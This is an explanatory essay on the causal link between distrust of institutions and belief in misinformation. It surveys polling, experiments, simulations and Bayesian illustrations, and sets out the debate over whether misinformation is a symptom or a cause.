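# Does distrust of institutions cause belief in misinformation, or does misinformation cause the distrust?

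## What the question asks and how trust and false belief are measured

People who distrust their government, the news media or scientific agencies tend to believe more false stories than others do. Researchers mostly accept this link but disagree about what explains it. Some hold that distrust comes first and makes people more likely to believe false claims. Others think that false claims spread first and reduce trust, that distrust and false belief reinforce each other, or that both result from something else, such as party loyalty or economic hardship. The answer matters for policy because governments and technology companies now label, trace and remove false content, including content made with AI, partly on the grounds that this will protect public trust.

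Suppose a woman named Jana distrusts her country's health ministry and believes that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, which it does not. Her distrust may have come first. During the pandemic the ministry bought overpriced masks from a minister's friend, and Jana stopped believing its announcements. When her sister later forwarded a post about autism, she did not believe the ministry's denial. Alternatively, Jana may have had no particular view of the ministry until she watched a video about vaccines and autism, believed it, and concluded that the officials who recommend the vaccine must be lying. In either case, a pollster would record low trust and a false belief.

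Real polls have the same limit. KFF, an American health-policy organisation, surveyed 2,480 US adults for its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026). Among people without a doctor or other provider they trusted, 46% thought it definitely or probably true that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of people with a trusted provider. The gap remained after KFF's analysts adjusted for age, race and ethnicity, education, party and insurance. This adjustment compares people who are alike on those traits, but it cannot show whether the lack of a trusted provider came before the belief. Someone who has decided that the vaccines kill may well stop trusting the doctor who offers them.

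### The terms, and a survey question for each

Institutional trust means confidence that a body such as a government, court, news outlet or scientific agency will act competently and in the public's interest. Trust in an individual, such as a family doctor, is related but distinct. Researchers usually measure institutional trust by asking people for a rating. For *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked people in 33 member countries, "how much do you trust the national government?" on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, 40% answered 6 or higher and 43% answered 4 or lower. The question doesn't specify whether it means trust in the government's competence or its honesty, so someone who thinks the government is honest but incompetent may give the same rating as someone who thinks it is competent but corrupt. *Perceived Exposure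 to Misinformation and Trust in Institutions in Four Countries* (Boulianne and Humprecht, 2023) used a narrower question, asking how much confidence people had in each institution to act in the public's best interests.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Surveys usually present a specific false claim, such as that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and the results depend on what they ask about it.

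Exposure means encountering misinformation, and researchers measure it best with records of what people viewed. Weeks and colleagues (2023) matched the web-browsing data of 671 American adults to their survey answers about their beliefs. Browsing data miss television, speeches and talk at work, which can matter a great deal. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, found that most supporters of Donald Trump saw little online content of any kind about election fraud around the 2020 and 2022 US elections, yet the myth of widespread fraud in 2020 has persisted. Either that belief needs very little online exposure or people pick it up elsewhere.

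Perceived exposure is a person's own report of having met false content. Boulianne and Humprecht asked about 12,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada how often in the past month they had "seen someone share misinformation" on social media. Such answers are a poor guide to actual exposure. In *People rely on their existing political beliefs to identify election misinformation* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 38 Australians sent in examples of what they considered political misinformation from the week before the 2025 federal election, and a professional fact checker assessed them. Of the 156 items with a reported verdict, the checker rated 10% false and 37% true, and most of the rest misleading, unsupported or lacking context. The participants' most common reason for calling something misinformation was that it contradicted what they already knew. The study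 is small, and all its participants came from four closely fought constituencies, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between their judgments and the checker's.

Memory errors also affect measures of exposure to misinformation. In May 2020, Kreps and Kriner showed 1,045 US adults a mix of false headlines about COVID-19 that had circulated widely and false headlines that the researchers had made up (*Assessing misinformation recall and accuracy perceptions*, 2023). For claims about fake treatments, 30% of respondents said they remembered the circulating headlines and about 27% said they remembered the invented ones, which leaves roughly 3% as an estimate of true recall. For claims about the virus's origins and the government's response, the estimate was 11%. Kreps and Kriner note that people forget things they have seen, so low recall does not prove low exposure.

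Uptake means coming to believe the false content. KFF asked people whether they had heard each claim, then asked separately whether they thought it was true. In the survey, 66% of adults had heard or read that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, while 4% thought this definitely true and another 22% thought it probably true. KFF's write-up treats the "heard" answers as exposure, but strictly they measure perceived exposure, and some of those people may have met the claim in an article debunking it. The size of the believing group depends on where the analyst draws the line. Here it is 4% if only "definitely true" counts and 26% if "probably true" counts as well. *Not so different after all?* (Wintterlin, 2025) reached 49% of a German sample by counting anyone who marked at least one of five false statements about COVID-19 as true.

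### Conspiracy belief as a stand-in

Many studies skip these questions and ask about conspiracy theories instead. A conspiracy theory explains an important event by a secret plot among powerful people, and *On the interplay of (dis)trust, conspiracy beliefs, and populism* (Thielmann) treats distrust of the powerful as one of its defining features. That makes conspiracy belief an awkward measure for testing whether distrust causes false belief. A widely used scale from *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder, Haffke and colleagues, 2013) has people rate from 0 to 10 how likely it is that "politicians usually do not tell us the true motives for their decisions". Agreeing with that statement expresses distrust, and the statement is not obviously false. English-speaking respondents rated it 8.1 on average.

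Measures of trust and false belief can overlap even more. The questionnaire for *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, a study of vaccine metaphors, includes a rating of trust in the government and, a little earlier, a claim that the government takes part in the murder of innocent people and hides it. Nobody can consistently trust a government completely and agree with that claim. If the two answers correlate, the researchers have partly measured the same attitude twice. Some accusations of conspiracy also turn out to be true, as Wintterlin notes of Watergate, and people who believe those accusations are not believing misinformation.

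Conspiracy beliefs and plain falsehoods also attract somewhat different people. *The different forms of COVID-19 misinformation and their consequences* (Enders, Uscinski and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,040 US adults about 11 dubious claims and found that the answers fell into separate clusters. Distrust of scientists was associated with belief in health falsehoods, such as those about the drug hydroxychloroquine. Conservatism and support for Trump were most strongly associated with the belief that officials had exaggerated the threat and the death toll.

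Schuster and Hofmann, however, used factor analysis, which checks which survey answers move together, and concluded in *Echoes of Political Suspicion* that political distrust and conspiracy mentality are related but distinct. In Wintterlin's survey, the trust gap was nearly as wide for simple COVID-19 falsehoods, which require no plot, as for conspiracy claims. On a seven-point scale of trust in politics, conspiracy believers averaged 2.99 and non-believers 4.26, while the averages for the simple falsehoods were 3.16 and 4.29. The comparison is limited because 1,007 of the 1,216 conspiracy believers also believed a falsehood, so the two groups of believers are mostly the same people. Conspiracy belief is still usable as a stand-in for false belief, but it probably exaggerates how closely distrust and false belief are related.

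### What a correlation can and cannot show

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures move together. If it is zero, a straight-line rule can't use one measure to help predict the other. If it is negative, one measure tends to be high where the other is low. In German data by Zimmermann and Kohring that Boulianne and Humprecht tabulate, the correlation between trust in the news media and belief in a set of false stories was between −0.24 and −0.37 when people answered questions about both at the same time.

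To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert results into standard deviations (SD). One SD is roughly the typical distance between a person and the average. In Wintterlin's survey, people who believed falsehoods scored about 1.1 points lower on trust in politics than people who didn't. The SD was about 1.4 points, so the gap was about 0.8 SD. A correlation of −0.3 between trust and false belief means that people one SD below average in trust are, on average, 0.3 SD above average in false belief. This tendency has many exceptions, including distrustful people who believe nothing false and trusting people who do.

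The correlation between trust and misinformation can be positive or negative, depending on what a study measures. Boulianne and Humprecht found that people who reported seeing more misinformation trusted the government slightly more, with a correlation of 0.17. If we read this as evidence about belief in misinformation, we would conclude the opposite of what the German data suggest. The figure dropped to 0.07 once they accounted for age, sex, education and political interest, which is consistent with a common cause, a third factor that affects both measures and makes them look connected. Reverse causation, where the supposed effect produces the supposed cause, can also mislead researchers. If Jana's video turns her against the ministry, a researcher could wrongly conclude that her distrust made her gullible.

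One way to avoid both traps is to assign people to experimental conditions at random. Where researchers cannot do that, they look for a natural experiment, in which an event or rule changes one thing for some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, in *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*, give the example of American cable television. A channel's position in the line-up affects how many people watch it, and that position varies from place to place more or less by chance. Researchers used this variation to show that watching unreliable news sources reduced social distancing early in the pandemic.

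### Three meanings of "comes first"

The question of which comes first has at least three meanings, and the answers can differ.

In its historical sense, the question is whether distrust or misinformation rose first in a society. Political trust has been falling for several decades, as Thielmann notes, so social media cannot have caused the whole decline. False content online could still be deepening it now.

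Another question is whether a person's trust or belief changed first. A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can show whether Jana's trust dropped before or after she started believing the autism story. This is better evidence than a single poll, but the earlier change need not have caused the later one. In measles, the cough usually appears some days before the rash, but the virus causes both, so treating the cough will not prevent the rash.

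For policy, the question is whether changing one of the two, and leaving everything else alone, would change the other. Tay and colleagues define causation this way, as the difference between the actual world and one identical except that the supposed cause is missing. An outcome can therefore have several causes. If Jana would have ended up less misinformed without the video, and also less misinformed had she trusted the ministry, then the video and the distrust are both causes, and arguing over which is the "real" one is a mistake. They compare the case to a fire that needs both a struck match and oxygen. A ministry with a fixed budget still has to choose between handling complaints properly and getting false posts taken down, so it needs to know how much each would change belief and trust.

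### Four causal patterns

Four arrangements of cause and effect could produce the link between distrust and false belief. They differ in what an intervention would achieve.

| Pattern | How it happens to Jana | If only her trust rose | If only her false belief went away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust produces false belief | The mask scandal comes first, so the ministry's denial fails to persuade her | Her belief weakens | Her trust stays low |
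| False belief produces distrust | The video comes first, and she decides that officials lie | Her belief stays | Her trust recovers |
| Each produces the other | Either comes first, and each then makes the other worse | Her belief weakens, which lifts trust further | Her trust recovers, which protects her from the next false story |
| A common cause produces both | She loses her job, say, and turns against officials and experts together | Her belief stays | Her trust stays low |

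The table assumes that effects reverse as easily as they occur, but they may not. If a false story lowers Jana's trust, her trust could stay low after she learns that the story was false.

A common cause could produce both distrust and false belief. Thielmann and Hilbig (2023), in *Generalized Dispositional Distrust as the Common Core of Populism and Conspiracy*, point to a general disposition to distrust other people. Party is another candidate. In the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust*, trust in government varies more with party and with people's sense of having a say in politics than with income or other social characteristics, and party could plausibly also shape what people believe. These causal patterns can also operate together, or differ by institution and by claim.

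False content can also lower trust among people who don't believe it. Tay and colleagues describe a Republican who correctly spots a Democrat's false claim, or the reverse, and thinks less of the other party. If Jana comes to believe that fakes are everywhere, she might trust all news less even though she has seen very few fakes and believed none of them. Removing false content, correcting false beliefs and easing the fear of being fooled are therefore separate interventions, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

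### Raising trust and raising deserved trust

Survey ratings measure how much people trust an institution, not whether it deserves that trust. Tay and colleagues, who take misinformation seriously as a cause of harm, accept that some politicians, scientists, media outlets and corporations have behaved in ways that warrant scepticism. The OECD goes further and treats the rise and fall of trust as useful because it pushes institutions to improve. Thielmann accepts that liberal political theory values a vigilant distrust of power, but suggests that this vigilance may matter less where courts, legal oversight and other checks already limit that power. That argument depends on the checks working, which distrustful people often doubt.

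People can also come to distrust an institution because of what it does, without first believing a false story about it. KFF ran a poll in February 2026, shortly after the Trump administration announced changes to the recommended childhood vaccine schedule. The share of Democrats who trusted the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for reliable vaccine information had fallen 9 percentage points in recent months, to 55%. A poll cannot prove that the changes caused the drop, but belief in vaccine myths is an unlikely explanation. Later that year, KFF found that Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to give mixed, uncertain answers about such myths.

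Trust in an institution is deserved when it matches how the institution actually behaves. An advertising campaign and an honest reform might raise the 0-to-10 rating by the same amount, but only the reform would give people better grounds for trust. Trust can also be too high. Boulianne and Humprecht cite a warning by Ognyanova and colleagues that confidence in government built on false stories can persuade citizens that nothing needs fixing. If Jana's ministry really did overpay a minister's friend for masks, her low rating is fair. A campaign that raised it without changing how the ministry buys things would leave her worse informed about the ministry, though possibly better informed about vaccines.

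## The case that distrust comes first

Few people can test a vaccine or audit a ministry's accounts, so everyone settles most factual questions by deciding whom to believe. Researchers who think distrust comes first start from this dependence. They argue that people who lose confidence in official sources lose their main protection against false claims, and then look for information where false claims are more common.

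Zimmermann and Kohring (2020), in *Mistrust, Disinforming News, and Vote Choice*, base the argument on a sociological account of trust. Modern societies leave specialised work to scientists, courts, journalists and governments. Citizens need these experts but cannot check most of what they do, so they have to take the risk of trusting them. After studying false news in Germany's 2017 election, Zimmermann and Kohring concluded that "the success of disinformation", meaning misinformation spread on purpose, "is also a defeat for democratic institutions".

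### From distrust to false belief

Distrust first makes corrections less convincing. After the mask scandal, the ministry's denial that the MMR vaccine causes autism no longer reassures Jana, though she may not believe the autism claim yet.

Someone who distrusts established news outlets still wants to know whether a vaccine is safe, so she looks elsewhere. Zimmermann and Kohring argue that people follow the news to orient themselves in a society too complex to observe directly. Those who distrust established outlets turn to alternative ones, especially online, for facts they suspect journalists have left out. Zimmermann and Kohring call this a need for "counter-orientation".

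Jana will probably see more falsehoods there, and see them more often. Zimmermann and Kohring cite experiments on the truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer after hearing it several times. They also give a separate reason why distrust of politics can lead people to believe misinformation. People tend to accept claims that suit what they already think, so a made-up story about a corrupt minister is easier to believe for someone who expects ministers to be corrupt.

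Distrust could expose people to more false stories by changing where they get their news, and it could also make them more likely to believe a false story when they see one. The evidence on exposure is thin. Over three survey waves, Zimmermann and Kohring showed 989 Germans 19 false headlines that had circulated online. About 43% remembered none of them, while 18% remembered five or more, which suggests that a minority sees far more false news than most people do. But participants also said they remembered 10.9% of the headlines that the researchers had invented, compared with 11.5% of the ones that had circulated, so much of the reported exposure is probably faulty memory. Their evidence on belief is stronger, because people with less trust at the start believed more of the false stories later.

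### What a denial is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much trust can matter. Suppose two readers hear a rumour that a vaccine batch contains glass, and both think it 20% likely to be true. The health ministry then denies it. How much the denial should change each reader's estimate depends on how often that reader thinks the ministry denies false rumours and how often it denies true ones.

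The trusting reader thinks the ministry denies 95% of false rumours and 10% of true ones. Out of 1,000 such rumours, 200 would be true and 800 false. The ministry would deny 20 of the true ones and 760 of the false ones, so 20 of its 780 denials would concern true rumours. The reader's belief falls from 20% to about 2.6%:

P(true, given a denial) = (0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.02 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.026

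The distrustful reader thinks the ministry denies true and false rumours equally often. If it denies 95% of both, 190 of its 950 denials are of true rumours, so her belief stays at 20%. Any other equal rate gives the same answer. For a more hostile reader, who thinks the ministry denies 95% of true rumours and only 60% of false ones, the denial would raise belief in the rumour from 20% to about 28%.

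None of these readers has reasoned badly. They disagree about the ministry, so a lesson in critical thinking would not necessarily bring them together.

So far, distrust of the ministry has only left the second reader's belief in the rumour at 20%, where it began. To end up believing the rumour, she needs something that seems to support it. Suppose she follows a video channel that she thinks repeats 80% of true rumours and 20% of false ones. When the channel repeats this rumour, her belief rises to 50%. A second channel that she considers equally reliable raises it to 80% if it didn't copy the first, but viewers often can't tell whether it did. If both channels actually repeat every rumour they hear, she has become fairly confident without any real evidence.

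The calculation is the same when the ministry is lying. If it denies a true rumour that the minister's friend sold overpriced masks, the trusting reader's belief in the rumour drops to 2.6%. Trust protects people from false beliefs only where the institution is mostly truthful. *Building Trust to Counter Misinformation*, from the American research institute Data & Society, makes the related point that communities whose perspectives governments and news organisations have long left out have little reason to accept those institutions as judges of what is true online.

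### Trust and national resilience

Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020), in *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, apply the same reasoning to whole countries. They expect resilience to be "lower in societies where distrust in professional news media is high", because distrustful people use fewer kinds of political sources and more of the platforms that carry disinformation. Low trust in news is one of seven conditions they list, along with populist rhetoric, polarisation, weak public broadcasters, fragmented audiences, a large advertising market and heavy use of social media.

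They scored 18 Western democracies on these conditions. Canada and 11 countries in northern and western Europe ranked as the most resilient. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a more vulnerable group, and the United States, in a group by itself, was the most vulnerable. In countries with higher media trust, fewer people reported seeing completely made-up stories in the past week, even after the researchers accounted for the other six conditions.

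This outcome is perceived exposure, and a distrustful public may simply call more ordinary news made up. When Humprecht and her co-authors replaced the survey answers with experts' ratings of how much governments and parties spread disinformation, media trust was no longer a statistically significant predictor. Only populism and social media use were, although populism had not significantly predicted the survey answers. Neither outcome measures belief, and 18 countries are very few for separating seven overlapping influences. In a later survey of six countries, Humprecht, Esser and colleagues studied people's willingness to share disinformation and found that the factors behind resilience varied by country.

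The benefit of trust also depends on who controls the news. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* extends the framework to the Visegrád countries of central Europe. The link between media trust and resilience in these countries varied with media capture, the control of news outlets by political or business interests. This fits the Bayesian example, because trust in a captured outlet can lead people to believe its falsehoods.

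### How much false news matters

If distrust comes first, false stories may mostly reach people who were already ready to believe them. *Misinformation on Misinformation* (Altay, Berriche and Acerbi, 2023) argues that misinformation often "preaches to the choir". In an interview for PsyPost's *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research*, Altay called misinformation "largely a symptom of deeper problems", including a lack of trust in institutions.

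In *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) used a simulation to compare two possible policy goals, getting people to reject misinformation and getting them to accept reliable news. They simulated 1,000 people, a few of whom saw a lot of news while most saw little. Drawing on studies of news diets in the United States and Europe, they assumed that 5% of items were misinformation. They counted everything from outlets that regularly publish false, deceptive or highly partisan news, but left out private chats, memes and individuals' own posts. Based on experiments with true and false headlines, they assumed that people accept 60% of reliable items and 30% of misinformation.

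The score is the percentage of all items that are reliable and accepted, minus the percentage that are misinformation and accepted. Out of 100 items, the simulated people on average accept 57 of the 95 reliable ones and 1.5 of the 5 that are misinformation, for a score of 55.5. If they accepted no misinformation, the score would rise by 1.5 points. If they instead accepted 61% of reliable items rather than 60%, it would rise by 0.95 points.

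Acerbi and his co-authors report that a small rise in the acceptance of reliable news does about as much good as eliminating belief in misinformation. The plain averages put the break-even point slightly higher, at a rise of about 1.6 percentage points. The rise can be so small because the simulated people reject 38 reliable items for every 1.5 false ones they accept.

The result holds under fairly large changes to the assumptions. If people accept 90% of misinformation, the break-even rise is still under 5 points. The researchers also tested a version in which each accepted falsehood makes people more likely to reject reliable news. Even when this effect was 100 times as strong as the opposite effect of reliable news on belief in falsehoods, a small gain in the acceptance of reliable news still did more good. They concluded that "more efforts should be devoted to improving acceptance of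 reliable information".

The simulation cannot show whether distrust causes false belief, because the simulated people have no attitudes towards institutions, only fixed or shifting chances of accepting an item. It shows where the larger loss would be if distrust makes people reject true news. It also leaves out how hard each change would be to bring about. Acerbi and his co-authors cite experiments in which a box explaining how journalists had reported a story made the story more credible, but labels rating the reliability of news outlets often had no effect.

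The most serious objection to the score is that it gives every item the same weight. A false claim that persuades parents to refuse a measles vaccine can do more harm than an accurate football report does good. If accepting a falsehood counts 20 times as much as accepting an ordinary true item, the break-even rise goes from 1.6 points to about 32.

Acerbi and his co-authors reply that a reliable item could counter each falsehood, and that accepting the counter would do as much good as accepting the falsehood does harm. Suppose that every falsehood does have such a counter, and that each counter, like each falsehood, matters as much as 20 ordinary items. Acceptance of reliable news would then have to rise by about 16 points, no longer a tiny gain, to match the benefit of ending all acceptance of misinformation. A one-point rise in the acceptance of reliable news would still do more good than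 a one-point fall in the acceptance of misinformation. The reply also assumes that people see the counter, but someone who has stopped following established news may never see it.

They also reply that most misinformation, including about COVID-19, seems to have had little effect on what people do. This empirical claim is open to dispute.

The simulation also relies on an average. It assumes that 5% of everyone's news is misinformation, whereas the distrust-first argument predicts that distrustful people will see much more. For someone whose news is half misinformation, ending belief in it would help as much as a 30-point rise in the acceptance of reliable news. The simulation may therefore describe the general public well but be a poor guide to Jana's case.

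### A German experiment on trust and credibility

Experiments can test whether people believe misinformation separately from whether they encounter it, by showing everyone the same kinds of story. In July 2020, for *Trust in a Digital World*, Lühring, Hameleers and colleagues gave 1,117 German adults two articles about COVID-19, one involving refugees and one involving runners. They randomly assigned people to accurate articles, misleading ones that took the same facts out of context, or fabricated ones. Participants rated each article's credibility, and the researchers combined answers about newspapers, broadcasters and journalists into a media-trust score from 1 to 7, which averaged 4.24.

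Overall, people found the fabricated articles less credible than the accurate ones, but those with very low media trust found the fabricated articles more credible. For the refugee article, the researchers' estimates imply that someone at the bottom of the trust scale would give the fabricated version about 4.3 out of 7 and the accurate version about 3.6. Someone at the top would give the fabricated version 3.0 and the accurate version 4.8.

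The fabricated and accurate articles receive equal credibility ratings at a trust score of about 2.7, more than one SD below average, so only a minority with low trust rated the fabricated one as more credible. For the articles about runners, the ratings are equal at about 2.3, and the fabricated article's advantage below that score is too small to distinguish from chance. Misleading content did better than fabricated content. People with trust scores below about 4.1, just under the average, rated the misleading refugee article as more credible than the accurate one.

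This is good evidence that distrust and belief in misinformation go together even when exposure is equal. It cannot show which came first, because the researchers randomised the articles but only measured trust. Some participants may have lost trust because they had believed similar stories before. Hostility to immigration could also have produced both the distrust and the belief, and that explanation is hard to dismiss because the result was stronger for the story about refugees than for the one about runners. To establish the direction, researchers would have to change people's trust at random and then measure what they believed.

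The experiment is also a weak test of how people weigh sources. Half the participants saw the articles as social media posts by an ordinary man they were asked to imagine as a friend or relative. This made no detectable difference to how credible the articles seemed. Nobody saw the same claim attributed to a ministry or a well-known newspaper, which is the comparison that matters most for Jana.

### Hardship as the source of distrust

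In *Of precarity and conspiracy*, Adam-Troian, Chayinska and colleagues propose a socio-functional model of where distrust comes from. They begin with precarity, a lasting sense of insecurity that comes from material strain. Precarity differs from poverty, since a family with a mortgage and an unstable job may feel less secure than a poorer family in social housing. In the model, precarity makes people distrust governments and elites, and this distrust leads them to believe conspiracy theories.

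Adam-Troian and his co-authors suggest that conspiracy theories give struggling people an explanation for their hardship and someone to blame. Believers also get a kind of revenge from hoping that the plotters will one day be punished. The details of the plot matter less than the idea that people at the top are harming people at the bottom. The researchers point out that this idea may contain some truth, since tax evasion by companies and rich individuals adds to inequality.

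They tested the model on survey data from 16 countries rated as free democracies, and on separate samples from France and Italy. In all three, people who felt less secure trusted institutions less, and both insecurity and distrust were associated with more conspiracy beliefs. Income and education did not fully account for these links. In France, however, the link between insecurity and belief in well-known conspiracy theories, such as that the moon landing was faked, disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

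The measures have weaknesses too. In the 16-country data, "conspiracy belief" included thinking that voters are often bribed, which may be accurate in some of those countries. It also overlapped with "trust", which meant confidence in elections.

All three surveys collected data only once, so they cannot establish the order of events in the model. Adamus, Šrol and colleagues (2025) followed Slovak adults over three waves in *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations between conspiracy beliefs* and did not find that precarity led to conspiracy belief through distrust.

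Even on the original estimates, trust accounted for only 10% to 30% of the link between precarity and conspiracy belief. The rest could reflect anxiety, poorer schooling or the mental strain of money worries. To the extent that hardship produces distrust and false belief separately, it is a common cause, and restoring trust without easing hardship would leave most of hardship's effect on belief in place.

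## The case that false content comes first

Distrust may have made the autism claim easier for Jana to accept, but she didn't think it up herself. Tay and colleagues argue that without misinformation, the only false beliefs would be ones people formed on their own. People do form some that way, such as superstitions and stereotypes, but few would have linked the MMR vaccine to autism if the media had not given fraudulent research so much coverage.

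That argument is about belief. To show that false content also reduces trust, researchers have to explain how a false story changes what someone thinks of an institution. In *Misinformation in action*, Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues (2020) do this for the news media. They define fake news as fabricated information that looks like news but comes from outlets without journalism's editorial standards. They argue that it can discredit the press by accusing journalists of "bias, complicity, and incompetence" or by contradicting their reporting, and that its mere existence may make real news less credible. Around the 2018 US midterm elections, people who visited fake-news sites ended up with slightly less trust in mainstream media than comparable people who didn't, though the researchers do not claim to have proved that the sites were the cause.

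### Four ways false content could lower trust

Some false stories accuse an institution directly. *Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020) examined 22 of the most popular stories that British Facebook pages had shared from junk-news sites. Eight named the BBC, the "mainstream media" or other established journalists in the headline or opening lines, and six of those alleged wrongdoing, bias or lying. Open Forum's *The real news about fake news* reports that disinformation about the Australian Electoral Commission during a 2023 referendum had a small but noticeable effect on trust, which stayed high overall.

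An accusation lowers a reader's trust in its target only if she gives it some credence, but it need not convince her. If Jana thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the electoral commission throws votes away, she already has reason to doubt the count. An accusation may also start from something true. *Different Spirals of Sameness* (2019), an analysis of 713,000 articles from 194 outlets, reports that conspiracy sites seized on a mistake in the mainstream media, which gave readers a reason to distrust it.

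Other false content makes an institution look wrong without mentioning it. Fact-checkers reviewed widely viewed posts on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain for Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). The most common misleading message was that diet, natural products or folk remedies can treat major diseases. Someone who believes that essential oils cure cancer will notice that her doctor disagrees, and may decide that the doctor is ignorant or lying.

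Bayes' rule shows how much damage this can do. Suppose Jana is 80% sure that her ministry is honest, by which she means that it denies 95% of false rumours and only 10% of true ones. She gives the other 20% to the possibility that it denies 95% of all rumours, true or false. She then watches the video, becomes certain that the vaccine causes autism, and hears the ministry deny it:

P(honest, given a denial) = (0.80 × 0.10) ÷ (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.08 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 0.30

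Her confidence in the ministry falls from 80% to about 30% after the denial, although the ministry told the truth. If the video had left her only 50% sure of the autism claim, her confidence would have fallen to about 69%. If she had been certain that the claim was false, her confidence would have stayed at 80%. This mechanism therefore works only if she at least partly believes the claim, and the more firmly she believes it, the more her confidence falls.

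Repetition can make a false accusation seem more believable, which is known as the truth effect. Someone could dismiss a story about hidden vaccine deaths in March, see it repeatedly, and find it plausible by June. Their trust in institutions would fall only once they half-believed the accusation. Outlets that copy the story from one another add to the effect, because they make it look more widely reported than it is.

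Tay and colleagues add that people repeat the gist of a story as well as the story itself. In their account, many separate falsehoods feed one narrative, which then spreads to people who never saw any of them. That could explain why the election-fraud myth persisted even though Lavigne and colleagues found that most Trump supporters saw little about it online.

A flood of fakes can lower trust even if nobody believes any of them. Suppose that after an earthquake Jana receives dozens of evacuation notices with the ministry's logo, and she knows that about half are forgeries but can't tell which. Even when a notice is genuine, she should give it only a 50% chance of being real. A neighbour who didn't know about the forgeries and took every notice at face value would trust the ministry more than she does. Tay and colleagues call the deliberate version "shock-and-chaos", meaning large volumes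 of content intended to confuse or exhaust people. In *Misinformation as strategy*, Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue that spreading uncertainty in this way has become a more prominent aim of disinformation.

A flood of false content works through what people think is false, so feeling surrounded by fakes could have the same effect as the fakes themselves. Researchers at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) (2026) asked 55 adults to record online content they found false, misleading or untrustworthy, and concluded that such encounters point to eroding trust and withdrawal from credible news. But the participants chose the examples, and when Park and colleagues had a fact checker assess a similar collection, few items were false. Tay and colleagues accept that public discussion of misinformation can itself make people less satisfied with electoral democracy.

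Tay and colleagues suggest that paltering, the use of selected true facts to mislead, may also change beliefs without affecting trust, because few people notice it. Crude nonsense, they suggest, may persuade almost nobody and still cause mistrust. Their data are hypothetical, so this is a prediction rather than a finding.

### False content that raises trust

All four mechanisms lower trust, but a false story that flatters an institution can raise it. In late 2018, Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, and most of the fake news that Ognyanova and her co-authors tracked leaned right. Moderates and conservatives who visited fake news sites reported more trust in political institutions afterwards than similar people who did not, while strong liberals who visited them reported less. The researchers suggest that moderates and conservatives accepted the pro-government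 claims, while strong liberals rejected them and thought worse of the government.

The same sites could therefore reduce trust in the press and increase trust in Congress. The average effect on trust across all readers could also be near zero even if false stories raised trust for some people and lowered it for others.

How long such changes last depends on what trust in government reflects. Some political scientists treat it as an attitude to institutions themselves, in which case false stories could do long-term harm. Others treat it mainly as agreement with whoever is in office. If they are right, much of the effect might reverse at the next change of government, when the same right-leaning sites would start attacking the people in power.

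Controls on false content might therefore lower trust in some places. If a government's supporters believe invented stories about its successes, removing those stories should reduce their trust, and that reduction would be justified.

### Symptom or cause

Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, accept that misinformation shapes the form of people's false beliefs, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But they say it does not follow that misinformation makes people refuse vaccines. In their view, deeper problems such as polarisation and mistrust both make misinformation appealing and explain the behaviour that others blame on it.

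They were answering *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024), in which the psychologists Ullrich Ecker and Stephan Lewandowsky and their co-authors argued that "misinformation has causal impacts on important beliefs and behaviors". Their reply to the symptom argument is that a symptom can itself do harm. A doctor can't ignore a fever just because an infection caused it, since the fever can cause dehydration. In the same way, hardship or distrust might make Jana receptive to the autism video, and the video might then reduce her trust further. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, say that a full account should include these indirect effects as well as the direct ones.

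This reply shows that a symptom can be a cause, but not that misinformation is one. Altay and Mercier could answer that the infection causes both the fever and the dehydration, so bringing down the fever would not help. However, their concession about the form of false beliefs is important, because misinformation could determine which institution a person turns against even if it did not create her distrust. Someone who distrusts authority in general may turn against the health ministry if she hears the autism story, and against the electoral commission if she hears one about stolen votes.

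Tay and colleagues also argue that which of two joint causes better explains an outcome depends partly on how common each one is. In their fire example, the match explains the blaze better than the oxygen does, because oxygen is almost everywhere. If distrust is common and a particular false claim is rare, the claim may better explain why one person refused a vaccine when her equally distrustful neighbour accepted it. But a rare claim cannot explain many refusals, so it matters how much false content people see.

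### How much false content people see

The main objection to the view that false content comes first is that most people rarely visit the sites that publish it. *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Bruns, 2026), a conference report on work by Ross Dahlke, says that about 16% of Americans visited at least one untrustworthy site around the 2024 presidential election, down from 26% in 2020 and 44% in 2016. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, which used the browsing records of 1,069 adults, found that the people who still visited these sites did so more often.

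Health sites show a similar pattern. Ben Lyons and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 US adults for four weeks (University of Utah, *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*). Only 13% visited a low-credibility health site, and these visits made up 3% of all health browsing.

These numbers limit how much distrust fake-news sites can explain. Suppose visiting them lowered each visitor's trust by half a point on a 0-to-10 scale and affected nobody else. With 16% of people visiting, the national average would fall by 0.08 points, far too little to account for widespread distrust.

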